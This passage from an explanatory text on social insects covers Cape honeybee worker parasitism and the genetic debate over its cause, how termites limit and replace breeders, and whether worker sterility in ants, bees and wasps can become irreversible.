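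Mated Cape queens do not reproduce in this way, but their eggs can, as an accident of laboratory technique showed. Oldroyd and colleagues anaesthetised queens with carbon dioxide during artificial insemination. Ten of 74 offspring from four Cape queens had three sets of chromosomes, two from the mother and one from the father, compared with none of 75 from four queens of the neighbouring subspecies. The obvious explanation is that two of the mother's nuclei had fused with each other and then with a sperm.

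Cape workers have other unusual traits that make them effective breeders. The figures are from *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* (Wallberg, Pirk and colleagues, 2016).

| | Ordinary workers | Cape workers |
|---|---|---|
| Unfertilised eggs with two sets of chromosomes | Under 1% | Over 99% |
| Egg tubes | 1–5 | 10–20 |
| Lifespan | About 6 weeks | 3–5 months (parasitic workers) |

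Cape colonies mostly function normally despite this. Workers rarely breed while their own queen is present, and most reproduction is sexual. During swarming, however, laying workers produce up to 10 per cent of the young workers and 40 to 60 per cent of the young queens.

A Cape worker has much more to gain at that point than an ordinary worker. She is related to her clone by 1 and to the average sister by about 0.3, so she gains about 0.7 by replacing a sister with a clone. An ordinary worker gains only 0.25 by replacing a brother with a son. Relatedness alone gives the other Cape workers no reason to eat the eggs, because a sister's clone is as closely related to them as that sister is and so, on average, as any daughter of the queen.

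### The search for the gene

Biologists have disagreed for decades about what makes the nuclei fuse. Breeding experiments, including those in *Thelytoky in Cape honeybees (Apis mellifera capensis) is controlled by a single recessive locus*, suggested that a single recessive gene is responsible, so a worker would need two copies of the Cape version to produce daughters. One team placed the gene on chromosome 13 and attributed thelytoky to a deletion of nine DNA letters. But Wallberg and colleagues report that a later study could not reproduce this result and found the same deletion in subspecies without thelytoky.

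Aumer, Stolle and colleagues (2019), in *A single SNP turns a social honey bee worker into a selfish parasite*, instead attributed thelytoky to a change in one DNA letter near *Ethr*, a hormone receptor gene on chromosome 1. They suggested that the surrounding region contains harmful variants held in balance, which would explain why the trait has not become established in other subspecies. Christmas, Smith and colleagues (2019) replied within months in *Social Parasitism in the Honeybee (Apis mellifera) Is Not Controlled by a Single SNP*. They pointed out that the mapping relied on the offspring of a single queen, and tested the claim against genomes from honeybees around the world.

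In 2020 Yagound and colleagues proposed a different gene, *GB45239* on chromosome 11. BEE lab's *Sex and the single bee*, from the Sydney group that did the work, explains the method. The researchers crossed Cape queens with males of the neighbouring subspecies, then crossed the hybrid daughters with Cape males. Half of the resulting workers should have two Cape copies of the gene and half only one. If the gene is recessive, only workers with two copies can have daughters. The researchers sequenced those daughters, about half of which should have two Cape copies of any unrelated part of the genome. Only the region around *GB45239* consistently matched thelytoky. Its Cape variants were present in every Cape bee examined and in no other honeybees worldwide.

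Comparing populations could not have settled the question. Wallberg and colleagues had already compared ten Cape bees with 20 other African honeybees and found only 45 single-letter differences that completely separated the two groups. These lay in or near four genes, including *Ethr* and *GB45239*. But Cape bees differ from their neighbours in many ways, and a gene for any of those differences could show the same pattern. For example, *Attack of the dark clones* (Patterson Rosa, Eimanifar and colleagues, 2021) linked the Cape bee's dark colour to *Ebony*, a gene very close to *Ethr* on chromosome 1.

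The evidence for *GB45239* is stronger because it comes from both a cross and a worldwide comparison. The gene also has a plausible function, since it probably helps separate chromosomes, and it is less active in the ovaries of thelytokous bees. The most direct test would be to alter the gene in an ordinary honeybee queen and see whether her workers had daughters.

Even if one gene causes thelytoky, that gene alone does not make a bee a parasite. Nearly all workers in the Cape bee's home range can produce daughters, yet most live and work in normal colonies. Wallberg and colleagues found signs of recent selection in many parts of the Cape bee genome, including genes that may affect hormones and ovary development. These other genes probably explain much of the parasites' success.

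### How a Cape worker takes over a colony

Cape workers usually parasitize *Apis mellifera scutellata*, the honeybee found north of the Cape. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* (Neumann and Pirk, 2019) outlines the process. A Cape worker enters the nest, activates her ovaries and begins to produce a queen-like mixture of pheromones. Her eggs develop into daughters that do the same. The host queen is lost at some point in the invasion. The parasites do none of the colony's work and no new host workers replace the old ones, so the colony dwindles and dies. Surviving parasites move to other nests.

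Parasitic Cape workers seem to get past two normal defences, nest guarding and worker policing. Neumann and Pirk cite a 2002 study by Beekman and colleagues, which found that guards at the nest entrance did not treat the parasites differently from other bees. In the same year, Martin and colleagues reported that the parasites evade policing, probably in the same way as anarchic workers.

The host queen is a more serious obstacle. Mumoki, Pirk and colleagues (2018), in *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens*, found active ovaries in only 11 per cent of 28 parasites from infested colonies with a queen, compared with all 36 from infested colonies without one. They had expected the parasites to breed whether or not the host queen was alive. The main queen compound, 9-ODA, made up 8 per cent of the parasites' mandibular gland secretion in colonies with a queen and 66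 per cent in colonies without one.

Mumoki and colleagues conclude that the host queen suppresses the parasites. But they sampled colonies in the field and did not remove queens experimentally, so the order of events is uncertain. A colony may be queenless because its parasites had already become fertile and displaced the queen. Parasites in colonies with a queen may have been younger or more recent arrivals. A quarter of them lacked a typical worker's secretion, so the queen's influence was incomplete. Mumoki and colleagues suggest that disease, poor nutrition or a queen in bad condition may determine which colonies the parasites take over.

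### Why a daughter is more dangerous than a son

A worker's son eats the colony's food and may take the place of one of the queen's sons, but he does no further harm because he leaves to mate and lays no eggs. A parasite's daughter can stay in the nest and lay eggs of her own, so each egg that survives may add another egg-layer.

Suppose a worker lays 200 eggs and policing destroys 98 per cent of them. If the eggs are male, the colony rears four extra males and still has one laying worker. If they are female and every survivor breeds as successfully as her mother, there are four laying workers in the next generation and 1,024 after five generations. Policing this strict would nearly eliminate workers' sons, but it would not stop the parasite unless each one left fewer than one successful daughter on average.

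Thelytoky also preserves the combination of genes that made the mother successful. An anarchic worker's son inherits only half of her genes, and his daughters get their other half from an unrelated queen, so a useful combination soon breaks up. A Cape worker's daughter, however, inherits nearly the whole combination, so selection can act on entire clones. The clone that breeds fastest in host colonies will displace the others.

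### The outbreak since 1990

That seems to have happened in northern South Africa, where all the parasitic workers found in the range of *A. m. scutellata* carry the genetic signature of one ancestral worker. Her descendants have spread over about 275,000 square kilometres, an area slightly larger than New Zealand. Biologists call them a pseudo-clone because they are not perfectly identical, since chromosomes can still exchange segments during meiosis. BEE lab estimates that she has had billions of descendants.

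The clone is very successful in the short term, but it depends on a supply of new hosts because its workers destroy each host colony and cannot lay enough eggs to sustain it as a queen would. A lineage that left its hosts alive for longer might do better over many years, but within a single nest a faster-breeding parasite outcompetes it.

Host colonies have some resistance. Neumann and Pirk put newly emerged bees into four *A. m. scutellata* colonies of about 3,000 bees each. Each colony received 50 workers from the clone, 50 ordinary Cape workers and 50 unrelated *A. m. scutellata* workers. After ten days the researchers removed any survivors, waited 36 hours and repeated the procedure with new bees.

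| Introduced bees | Average daily loss, first exposure | Average daily loss, second exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic clone | 19.7% | 39.4% |
| Ordinary Cape workers | 16.8% | 31.4% |
| Hosts' own subspecies | 13.8% | 21.3% |

Cape workers need about 6.5 days on average to become fertile. If the average rates held steady, about 24 per cent of the clone would last that long on first exposure and 4 per cent on the second. Neumann and Pirk think the hosts may learn the intruders' odour, and that the clone's odour is easy to learn because its members are so alike.

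The increase may simply reflect hosts becoming stricter towards all strangers as the season or the state of the colony changed. They also removed workers of their own subspecies faster, and because all four colonies received both sets of bees, the second trial had no colony meeting parasites for the first time as a comparison. However, the loss of clone workers doubled, a larger rise than in the other groups. Even if few parasites survive, a colony may not be safe for long if more keep arriving, since a single survivor can start the process again.

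The outbreak was still going on thirty years after it began. In 2020 the University of Sydney estimated that Cape parasites were causing the loss of 10,000 commercial colonies a year. *Anniversary of a beekeeper's discovery of thelytoky in Cape honey bees* (Mumoki, Pirk and colleagues, 2022) reported that laying Cape workers were still harming South African beekeeping, with heavier losses in the north.

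## How do termites limit breeding when most members could breed?

Many termite colonies can replace both their king and queen, because most of the helpers are immature insects that can still moult into breeders. By contrast, a honeybee colony that loses its queen too late to raise another can rear only a last batch of males before it dies. Termites evolved from cockroaches, separately from ants, bees and wasps. Their young can walk from the start, and in many species they do the colony's work while still growing.

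A termite king stays with the queen and keeps fertilising her eggs. Helpers of both sexes have two sets of chromosomes, so unlike a honeybee worker, an unmated helper cannot produce sons. To breed, a helper normally has to develop into a breeding form and find a mate, usually inside the nest.

### Relatedness in a termite family

The offspring of an unrelated founding king and queen are full siblings, related to each other by 0.5 whatever their sex. A termite that leaves and breeds with an unrelated mate is also related to its offspring by 0.5. But a helper that breeds at home usually mates with a close relative. Its relatedness to any brood is the average of its relatedness to the two parents, counting its relatedness to itself as 1.

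| Parents of the brood | Relatedness to a helper that does not breed | Relatedness to the daughter that breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Founding king and queen | 0.5 | 0.5 (as siblings) |
| King and one of his daughters | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A son and a daughter | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A daughter who takes her mother's place gains 0.25 in relatedness for each offspring, as much as a honeybee worker gains by replacing a brother with a son. But she benefits only if she rears more than two-thirds as many young as her mother would have. Replacement queens tend to lay fewer eggs, and inbreeding may weaken their young. Once her mother is dead, that threshold no longer applies, so conflict should be strongest over which sibling succeeds her.

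Non-breeding helpers are equally related to the brood in all three cases, so relatedness gives them no reason to favour one breeder over another. They still benefit from having a productive breeder.

### Kings, queens and their replacements

In *Diversity of Termite Breeding Systems*, Vargo (2019) distinguishes primary breeders from replacement breeders. Primary kings and queens are the only true adults in a colony. They grow wings, leave the nest in a mating flight, pair up and found a new colony. Replacement breeders, called neotenics, never fly. Some develop from nymphs, immatures with wing pads, and others from workers, which lack them.

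Neotenics occur in about 62 per cent of the genera of lower termites, which have protozoa in their guts, but in only about 13 per cent of the genera of higher termites, which lack them. A neotenic usually lays fewer eggs than a primary queen, but a colony may have many neotenics, and together they can lay far more than she did. In six species of lower termite, even some soldiers can breed.

### After the king and queen die

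The drywood termite *Cryptotermes secundus* lives in dead mangrove trees in northern Australia. According to *Molecular basis for the reproductive division of labour in a lower termite*, a worker can become a neotenic in one moult, a sterile soldier in two, or a winged adult in several. It can also moult and remain a worker.

Researchers can start a succession by separating workers from their king and queen. In *Transcriptomic analyses of the termite, Cryptotermes secundus, reveal a gene network*, researchers set up more than 80 groups of at least 30 workers, and replacement queens developed after about two weeks. *Extended longevity of termite kings and queens* reports that in another lower termite, *Prorhinotermes simplex*, several neotenics of both sexes began to appear about ten days after researchers isolated groups of 50 workers and ten soldiers.

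Ratnieks and Wenseleers note that in some lower termites, many more helpers become breeders than the one male and one female the colony needs, and the colony kills the rest. In *Is there conflict over direct reproduction in lower termite colonies?*, Hoffmann and Korb (2011) watched *C. secundus* replace its royal pair. They saw no open conflict at first, but the killing of some neotenics (helpers that had become breeders) showed that the helpers had not settled the succession peacefully.

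The termites that inherited the breeding position had butted their nestmates more than others did, but butting alone was not enough to keep it. Neotenics that kept the position also fed nestmates fluid from the anus, a common way of sharing food among termites, more often than those that were later killed. Hoffmann and Korb suggest that this feeding may be an honest signal of quality. It might also affect the nestmates' development directly, and the observations cannot distinguish between these explanations.

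They also propose a "fair lottery" that would reduce the number of rivals without fighting. A helper can become a neotenic only during a short, sensitive part of its development, so chance decides which helpers are ready when a breeder dies. As with surplus queens in *Melipona* bees, the killing probably does little to discourage helpers from trying to breed.

Replacing the king and queen seems to do the colony little harm. In *Ecological competition favours cooperation in termite societies*, Korb and Foster found that losing the pair had no detectable effect by itself in two-year experiments with *C. secundus* and a related species, and most colonies survived.

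Helpers may also inherit sooner when colonies meet. Vargo describes how young colonies of the dampwood termite *Zootermopsis nevadensis* live close together in fallen trees. When two colonies meet, a king or queen often dies and the colonies merge, which gives helpers an opportunity to breed. Barbara Thorne and colleagues proposed that this "accelerated inheritance" helped termite societies to evolve, because a helper might have a better chance of breeding by staying than by founding a colony alone, a choice much like the one a subordinate paper wasp faces.

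Merging also brings unrelated families together, so helpers are no longer equally related to all the brood. In Charles Darwin University's *How little brains solve big problems* (2025), the biologist Judith Korb says that termites in colonies with several kings and queens favour their closest relatives when food is short, but feed everyone when it is plentiful.

### The scent that prevents new queens

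While the king and queen are alive, something must keep helpers from moulting into neotenics. In small colonies that live in one piece of wood, physical contact seems to matter. Matsuura's *Multifunctional Queen Pheromone and Maintenance of Reproductive Harmony in Termite Colonies* cites two such species in which 48 hours without a breeder is enough to trigger neotenic development. In a large underground colony, few termites ever touch the queen, but an airborne chemical can reach many more.

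Matsuura's group identified the first such chemical in *Reticulitermes speratus*, a common Japanese termite whose mature colonies usually have one king and an average of 55 replacement queens. They compared groups of helpers kept with and without a fertile queen, and found that her presence greatly reduced the number of new queens but did not significantly affect the number of new kings. The effect persisted when they enclosed queens in double-mesh cages, so it did not depend on touch.

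The researchers then analysed the air around 100 queens and found two compounds that workers and nymphs did not produce, the ester n-butyl-n-butyrate and the alcohol 2-methyl-1-butanol, in a ratio of about two to one. To test them, the researchers soaked an unglazed ceramic ball with a synthetic blend and put it in an outer dish. The vapour drifted slowly through a small opening into an inner dish of workers. The blend strongly suppressed the development of new queens, but neither compound worked alone. New kings developed as usual, and nobody has yet identified a pheromone that prevents this.

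Eggs give off the same two compounds. Adding 100 eggs a day to a queenless group reduced the number of new queens, while adding 20 a day made no significant difference. The compounds also limit laying by established queens, so they regulate the colony's total egg production as well as its number of breeders. Groups with three queens produced about as many eggs as groups with one, and synthetic pheromone reduced laying in both.

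Queens that stopped laying after researchers took them from the nest also stopped producing detectable amounts of the compounds. This link with fertility fits the honest signal account but, as in bees, does not rule out queen control. The compounds may originally have protected eggs from disease, since they slow the growth of a fungus that lives among termite eggs.

The only other termite pheromone known to prevent new queens is nerolidol, an alcohol found in the queens and eggs of *Embiratermes neotenicus*. *Identification of a queen primer pheromone in higher termites* describes how researchers in French Guiana tested it. They kept groups of nine female nymphs with workers and soldiers for three days and counted how many of the 45 nymphs in each treatment became queens.

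| Treatment | New queens |
|---|---|
| Solvent only | 13 |
| Nerolidol equal to one queen's output | 6 |
| Nerolidol equal to ten queens' output | 2 |
| Ten live queens | 2 |

The effect of the lower dose did not differ significantly from that of the solvent. The higher dose matched the effect of live queens and is realistic, because these colonies have tens to hundreds of queens. It also worked in two other colonies when a mesh kept the nymphs from touching the source.

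Researchers know more about how termites make these scents than about how they respond to them. *Expansion of the geranylgeranyl pyrophosphate synthase gene family* (2026) links the evolution of terpenoids, the family of compounds that includes nerolidol, to duplication of the genes for an enzyme that helps make them. But *Comparative Expression Analysis of Olfactory Receptor Genes* (2025) notes that it is still unclear how termites detect and process the pheromones that regulate caste.

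### How termites recognise their royals

Recognising existing breeders is separate from preventing new ones. Workers of *Reticulitermes flavipes*, a North American relative of *R. speratus*, shake their bodies rapidly when they meet a king or queen. Funaro, Böröczky and colleagues counted an average of 23 shakes around a replacement queen and 42 around a replacement king, but only six around a worker (*Identification of a queen and king recognition pheromone in the subterranean termite*, 2018).

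Replacement kings and queens carry heneicosane, a hydrocarbon not found on workers. Termites shook more around small glass rods coated with heneicosane than around rods treated only with solvent. Adding an extract from workers' bodies strengthened the response, so termites apparently need to detect the royal compound against a background of familiar worker compounds. A similar hydrocarbon that all castes carry did not increase shaking. The doses were high, equal to the amount on about three to 300 queens, though insects often respond less to pheromones on artificial surfaces.

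Heneicosane cannot be the whole royal signal. *Distinct chemical blends produced by different reproductive castes in the subterranean termite* reports that most replacement breeders (neotenics) carry it but that primary kings and queens do not. Funaro and colleagues did not test whether it prevents new breeders from developing, and they doubt that it does, because both sexes carry it. Vargo reports that in this species a neotenic inhibits workers of its own sex from becoming breeders and stimulates workers of the opposite sex to do so, which would require at least two different signals.

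Research on *C. secundus* suggests that surface chemicals affect succession. Funaro and colleagues describe experiments that suppressed *Neofem4*, a gene that is very active in queens and helps to make hydrocarbons. Workers then had trouble recognising the queen and became more aggressive. Matsuura cites another queen gene, *Neofem2*, as necessary for suppressing workers' reproduction in the same species.

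### Queens from unfertilised eggs

In some termites, the founding queen produces her replacements without the king's sperm. Biologists call this asexual queen succession, and Matsuura and colleagues first described it in *R. speratus* in 2009.

1. A primary king and queen found a colony and produce workers sexually.
2. Before she dies, the queen also lays eggs that develop without sperm. They restore their second set of chromosomes and become daughters with no father.
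3. These daughters develop into neotenic queens and mate with the original king, who outlives their mother.
4. They produce workers and winged adults sexually, and further replacement queens asexually.

*R. speratus* queens prevent some eggs from being fertilized by making them without the tiny pores through which sperm enter. Termite queens cannot control the release of sperm as an egg passes, the way honeybee queens can. *R. speratus* queens lay more eggs without pores as they age, so replacement queens become more common.

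The founding queen passes on more of her genes if her replacement is a daughter she produced asexually. If an ordinary daughter replaced her and mated with the king, their offspring would get only a quarter of their genes from the old queen and three-quarters from the king. With an asexually produced daughter, half still come from the old queen. The king cannot copy himself this way, and if he dies and one of their sons replaces him, the old queen's share rises to three-quarters (*The Longevity of Colonies of Fungus-Growing Termites*).

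The colony also avoids inbreeding while the king lives, because he is unrelated to his new mates. Helpers are related to the new queens' offspring by 0.5 on average, the same as to the founding queen's offspring. One *R. speratus* colony had 676 neotenic queens, so succession can greatly increase egg production without changing what helpers gain by rearing the brood.

This arrangement works only if the asexual daughters become queens and the sexually produced ones do not. In the *E. neotenicus* experiments, about a quarter of the genotyped asexual females became queens, compared with two of the 37 sexually produced females, which normally grow wings and leave. Pheromone therefore seems to regulate when a reserve of asexual nymphs matures, while something about a nymph's origin seems to determine whether she belongs to that reserve.

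It remains uncertain why daughters from unfertilised eggs are more likely to become neotenics. Vargo describes a genetic model of caste in *R. speratus* that worked in the laboratory but failed to predict the castes in field colonies. A newer model proposes that parents leave chemical marks on the genes they pass on, but it still needs confirmation. The link may have evolved before asexual succession. In *R. okinawanus*, which does not use asexual succession, a third of the daughters from unfertilised eggs became neotenics, compared with none of the sexually produced daughters.

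Asexual succession has evolved several times. Hellemans, Dolejšová and colleagues (2019), in *Widespread occurrence of asexual reproduction in higher termites of the Termes group*, count six species from three lineages. Species differ in how their chromosomes recombine. *E. neotenicus* uses much the same method as Cape honeybee workers, which keeps most of the mother's genetic variation, while *R. speratus* daughters lose nearly all of it. The ability to lay viable unfertilised eggs probably evolved before asexual succession. Kobayashi and Miyaguni (2016), in *Facultative parthenogenesis in the Ryukyu drywood termite Neotermes koshunensis*, found that isolated females could lay such eggs, although fewer hatched than when a male was present.

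### Do termites police eggs?

Neither Vargo nor Matsuura describes anything in termites like the egg policing of honeybees. Matsuura's experiments show that workers protect eggs by carrying them to nursery chambers, licking them and coating them with antibiotic substances. Workers even tend glass beads of the right size and shape if the beads carry two proteins found on eggs. A fungus exploits this behavior by forming egg-like balls, which workers gather into the same piles as the eggs.

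The researchers did not compare eggs from rival mothers, so these results do not show that termites would accept eggs from every female in the nest. But there are good reasons to expect less egg policing in termites than in bees. A helper usually has to become a neotenic before it can breed, so nestmates can attack the new breeder instead of searching for its eggs. In a family founded by one pair, helpers also gain nothing in relatedness by replacing one breeder's eggs with another's. The killing of surplus neotenics is more like the attacks on would-be breeders in queenless ants than like egg policing in bees.

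### Workers with fewer ways to breed

Many termites are less flexible than *C. secundus*. Isolated *R. speratus* workers can become neotenics, but all 3,029 neotenics that Matsuura's group examined from natural colonies had developed from nymphs. Nymphs apparently fill breeding vacancies first, so a worker in an ordinary colony has little chance of breeding even though it is physically able to.

Most higher termites have no known neotenics, though there are exceptions such as *Nasutitermes takasagoensis*, whose workers can become breeders after the primary queen dies. Vargo cites a study of *Labiotermes labralis*, a soil-feeding species from South America, in which each of the 17 colonies consisted of a single pair's offspring. Where workers have lost the ability to become breeders, the colony no longer needs pheromones or fighting to stop them. Some higher termites instead replace a dead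 king or queen with winged adults reared in the nest, a caste that was already going to breed.

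## When does worker sterility become irreversible?

Some termite workers can breed after one more moult, while others can never breed. Workers of ants, bees and wasps vary just as widely, although biologists often describe them all as sterile. A honeybee worker can start laying eggs within weeks after her colony loses its queen, whereas a pharaoh ant (*Monomorium pharaonis*) worker can never lay eggs because she has no ovaries.

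### Four kinds of sterility

A worker with inactive ovaries could still lay eggs if conditions changed. A worker that cannot mate usually cannot produce daughters, but in ants, bees and wasps she can still produce sons. Some workers lay only food eggs, which never develop and which other members of the colony eat. Others have no ovaries. These conditions can overlap. Honeybee workers, for example, cannot mate, and their ovaries are also inactive while the colony has a queen.

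| Workers | Can mate | Have ovaries | Offspring they can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dinoponera quadriceps*, Indian jumping ant | Yes | Yes | Sons and daughters |
| Honeybees, bumblebees, vespine wasps | No | Yes | Normally only sons |
| Florida carpenter ant | No | Yes | Sons, but only after a long delay |
| Ants that lay only food eggs | No | Yes | None |
| Pharaoh ant | No | No | None |

*Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers* sorts 546 ant species by which offspring their workers are physically able to produce. In 11 per cent, workers can produce both sexes, in 47 per cent only sons, and in 42 per cent none. Bourke describes the loss of ovaries in ants as relatively rare, but the two accounts may be compatible, because a worker that has ovaries but lays only food eggs also cannot produce offspring.

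### How workers lose the ability to lay

A honeybee worker's ovaries are much smaller than a queen's, but they still work. *Notch signalling mediates reproductive constraint in the adult worker honeybee* (Duncan, Hyink and Dearden, 2016) reports that chemically blocking Notch signalling activated workers' ovaries despite the queen's pheromone. The pheromone therefore suppresses ovaries that could otherwise become active.

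In other species, the defect is in the egg. A normal egg carries certain molecules at its rear end that the embryo needs, including a protein called Vasa and the RNA of a gene called *nanos*. The 2008 study *Sequence and expression pattern of the germ line marker vasa* examined ants whose workers lay both viable eggs and food eggs. Vasa and *nanos* stayed at the rear of the viable eggs but apparently failed to settle there in the food eggs. A small change in where a few molecules settle might therefore stop a worker from having sons while leaving her able to feed the colony with her eggs. Selection might then preserve her ovaries because they still produce food.

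The Florida carpenter ant, *Camponotus floridanus*, seems to be an intermediate case. Doebeli and Abouheif (2016), in *Modeling evolutionary transitions in social insects*, report that Vasa is misplaced in many of its workers' developing eggs. Queenless workers take about 60 days to start laying, and 32 to 58 per cent of the groups that Moore and Liebig cite had not laid after 160 days. Since some groups did lay, the species has not lost worker reproduction, but many workers may die before they lay.

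Pharaoh ant workers have no ovaries. In *Static allometries of caste-associated traits vary with genotype but not environment* (2025), worker larvae given a chemical that mimics juvenile hormone grew into larger adults with more queen-like bodies, but they still lacked ovaries. This is probably because worker embryos in this species lack the group of cells from which ovaries and eggs develop. *Canalized gene expression during development mediates caste differentiation in ants* contrasts pharaoh ants, whose caste is settled in the early embryo, with most ants, whose caste is settled later. Extra food or hormone given to pharaoh ant larvae would therefore come too late to make a worker fertile.

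### The point-of-no-return argument

In the early 1970s the biologist E. O. Wilson suggested that a highly social lineage might eventually accumulate so many interlocking adaptations that it could not return to solitary life. Boomsma and Gawne (2018), in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, place that point where every colony member becomes either a breeder or an unmated worker for life, with a body suited to that role. They call such a colony a superorganism, following the entomologist William Morton Wheeler, who compared queens to an animal's reproductive cells and workers to the rest of its body.

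By this definition, ants, vespine wasps, higher termites, honeybees, stingless bees and bumblebees have all passed the point of no return. Paper wasps and lower termites have not, because many of their helpers could still become breeders. Honeybees qualify even though their workers can lay eggs that become sons, because the test is whether workers can mate.

Boomsma and Gawne argue that worker sterility can become irreversible only in lineages with lifetime monogamy, because a worker is then as closely related to her siblings as to her own offspring, and even a slight advantage in rearing siblings favours helping. If the queen had two mates, average relatedness to siblings would fall from 0.5 to 0.375, and a worker would have to rear at least four siblings for every three offspring she gave up.

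In this account, monogamy is necessary but not sufficient. Helping must also remain the better option for a huge number of generations while selection changes how workers develop. Once workers can no longer mate, queens can mate with more males, or colonies can have more queens, without undoing the change.

The main evidence for monogamy comes from evolutionary trees. Hughes and colleagues reconstructed eight origins of social life in ants, bees and wasps, and inferred that queens mated only once in each case. Olejarz, Allen and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics*, object that this would be unsurprising if queens in most ancestral species mated once anyway. All eight origins were also in haplodiploid species, which does not prove that haplodiploidy caused them. The objection weakens the evidence, but it does not show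 that a permanent worker caste ever evolved under a queen with several mates.

### Was there a single point?

Reviewing a later version of Boomsma's argument, Bourke agrees that equal relatedness to siblings and offspring matters, but doubts it is enough to make workers give up mating. A worker who can still mate may inherit the colony, and her chances are best where colonies are small. The first insect societies were probably small, so selection should have preserved workers' ability to mate until colonies grew and the chance of inheriting became negligible.

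He also questions whether helping could stay beneficial for so long in a changing environment. It might if colony growth reinforced itself. Less conflict would make a colony more productive and therefore larger, and each worker in a larger colony would have less chance of replacing the queen. On this view, sterility evolved gradually. Bumblebee and vespine wasp workers do not mate but still have the organ in which a queen stores sperm, which is easier to explain if workers lost their reproductive abilities one at a time.

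Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a superorganism. Helanterä (2016), in *An Organismal Perspective on the Evolution of Insect Societies*, judges colonies by how closely their members' evolutionary interests coincide, and thinks the match is closest where queens and workers have distinct bodies. Bourke notes that naked mole-rats and some tropical wasps have no permanent worker caste, yet neither breeders nor helpers can reproduce without the other. Fixed castes may therefore be only one way to make individuals depend on a colony.

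### Have any lineages come back?

*Social complexity in bees is not sufficient to explain lack of reversions* (2007) reports that halictine sweat bees evolved social life three times and may have lost it as many as 12 times. It counts no losses in ants, termites, vespid wasps, or the group that includes honeybees and bumblebees. This contrast suggests a point of no return but does not show that fixed castes are the barrier, because vespid wasps and termites include species that have not reached that point by Boomsma and Gawne's definition, namely paper wasps and lower termites. The age of a society may also matter, since social life is more than 65 million years old in the four groups without losses and only 20 to 22 million years old in halictine bees.

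Some parasitic ants have lost the worker caste. *Multiple Convergent Origins of Workerlessness and Inbreeding* (2015) describes how this happened repeatedly in the genus *Myrmoxenus*. Boomsma and Gawne call such cases secondary reductions rather than reversals, because the parasites depend on another species' workers instead of returning to a free-living, solitary life. They cite a comparison with *Sacculina*, a parasitic crustacean that has lost many of its body tissues but is still an animal. *Hybridization enables the fixation of selfish queen genotypes in eusocial colonies* explains a different dependence on another species in some *Cataglyphis* desert ants, whose queens produce workers only by mating with that species' males.

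Queenless ants are harder to reconcile with Boomsma and Gawne's view. They place ants beyond the point of no return, where workers do not mate, yet *D. quadriceps* workers do mate and have completely replaced the queen caste. If their ancestors never lost the ability to mate, ants did not all pass that point together at their origin. If the workers regained it, the loss was reversible. Boomsma and Gawne allow that ants can later lose a caste, and none of these ants lives alone, so queenless ants are consistent with the claim that no superorganism returns to solitary life. The claim that a superorganism's workers never mate again is more doubtful.

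The survey of ant species estimates that workers lost the capacity for sexual reproduction about 16 times and regained it about five times. Complete sterility evolved about 17 times and disappeared about 20 times. Losses can outnumber origins because several descendants of one sterile lineage may each become fertile again. The survey excluded parasitic ants, so they do not account for these reversals.

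These numbers are estimates from a statistical model, not observed events. The relationships among species within most ant genera are largely unknown, and the researchers sometimes assumed that a species' workers resembled those of its relatives. Some of the reversals may also have involved workers that still had ovaries, and restoring viable eggs should be much easier than rebuilding a missing organ.

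Workers may be able to regain lost ovaries over evolutionary time, because queens and workers develop from the same genes. Queens need working ovaries in every generation, so selection preserves the genes for making ovaries even if workers never use those genes. Something similar seems to have happened with ocelli, the small simple eyes on top of the head in winged ants. *Latent gene network expression underlies partial re-evolution of a polyphenic trait* (2026) found that Florida carpenter ant workers, which have no ocelli, still switch on some of the genes for making ocelli when they are larvae. In related species, workers have regained a single ocellus. Ovaries might be harder to recover if the cells that form them are missing from the embryo, and nobody has yet restored them in pharaoh ant workers.

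### Did policing come before sterility?

Ratnieks and Wenseleers's account of enforced altruism suggests one possible order of events, in which policing left workers little to gain from laying eggs, workers evolved to abstain, and selection to maintain their ovaries then weakened. In the alternative order, workers became committed to their caste early in development, and where they also lost their ovaries, they could lay no eggs for others to police.

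Boomsma and Gawne are closer to the second view, but they do not rule out early policing. They think the first superorganisms had small colonies in which the queen probably stopped workers from laying, and that worker policing mostly developed later, as queens mated with more males or colonies came to have more queens. Honeybee workers cannot mate but still lay eggs that other workers destroy, so caste commitment alone cannot have made policing unnecessary in honeybees.

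The ant survey suggests that workers stopped reproducing alongside a queen before they lost the ability to reproduce. Its best estimate is that workers of the ancestral ant could mate and have offspring of both sexes, but produced none while their colony had a queen. The estimate that they had this full reproductive capacity is very uncertain, with a probability of 0.59 (range under 0.01 to 0.97). The estimate that they did not breed alongside a queen is firmer, with a probability of 0.78 (range 0.50 to 0.99).

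Even that figure depends on how researchers classify living species. The survey found no offspring of workers in normal colonies for 95 per cent of the ant species with data. But *Origin, behaviour, and genetics of reproductive workers in an invasive ant* (2021) cites a count of 90 species of ants, bees and wasps, in 69 of which workers produced at least some males in colonies with a queen. That count covered only species whose workers have functional ovaries, which explains part of the difference. It may also have included species in which workers' sons are very rare.

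If restraint did come first, policing may not have caused it. Across 60 ant species, the survey found no link between queens' mating frequency and workers' capacity to reproduce. Worker policing should be more common where queens have many mates, so if it caused sterility, those species should have more sterile workers. The result counts against worker policing as the general cause of sterility, though queens also police, and workers sometimes police even when the queen has mated only once.

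The loss of mating and the loss of all reproduction may have had different causes. Ant workers more often lost the ability to mate in species with large colonies, as Bourke's argument predicts. The same method gave no evidence that colony size affected the evolution of complete sterility. A worker in a large colony has little chance of becoming its queen, but if the queen dies, the workers can still rear sons together.

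Genetic evidence may eventually help settle the order. *Transposable elements as evolutionary catalysts of ant macrodiversity* (2026) reports that ants with fully sterile workers have fewer of a certain type of transposable element, a DNA sequence that can copy itself to other parts of the genome. In one fruit fly, elements of this type can make the ovaries waste away. Ants might once have used them to suppress workers' ovaries, then lost the elements once workers no longer had ovaries. This would put suppression first, but the hypothesis so far rests only on a correlation. Testing it would require comparing the elements' activity in active and inactive worker ovaries.

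### The price of having no ovaries

Ovaries remain useful to workers even under policing, because orphaned workers usually stop policing and can rear a last batch of males. Workers without ovaries cannot do this, so selection should favour losing ovaries only if the colony gains something in return, such as more work or less conflict.

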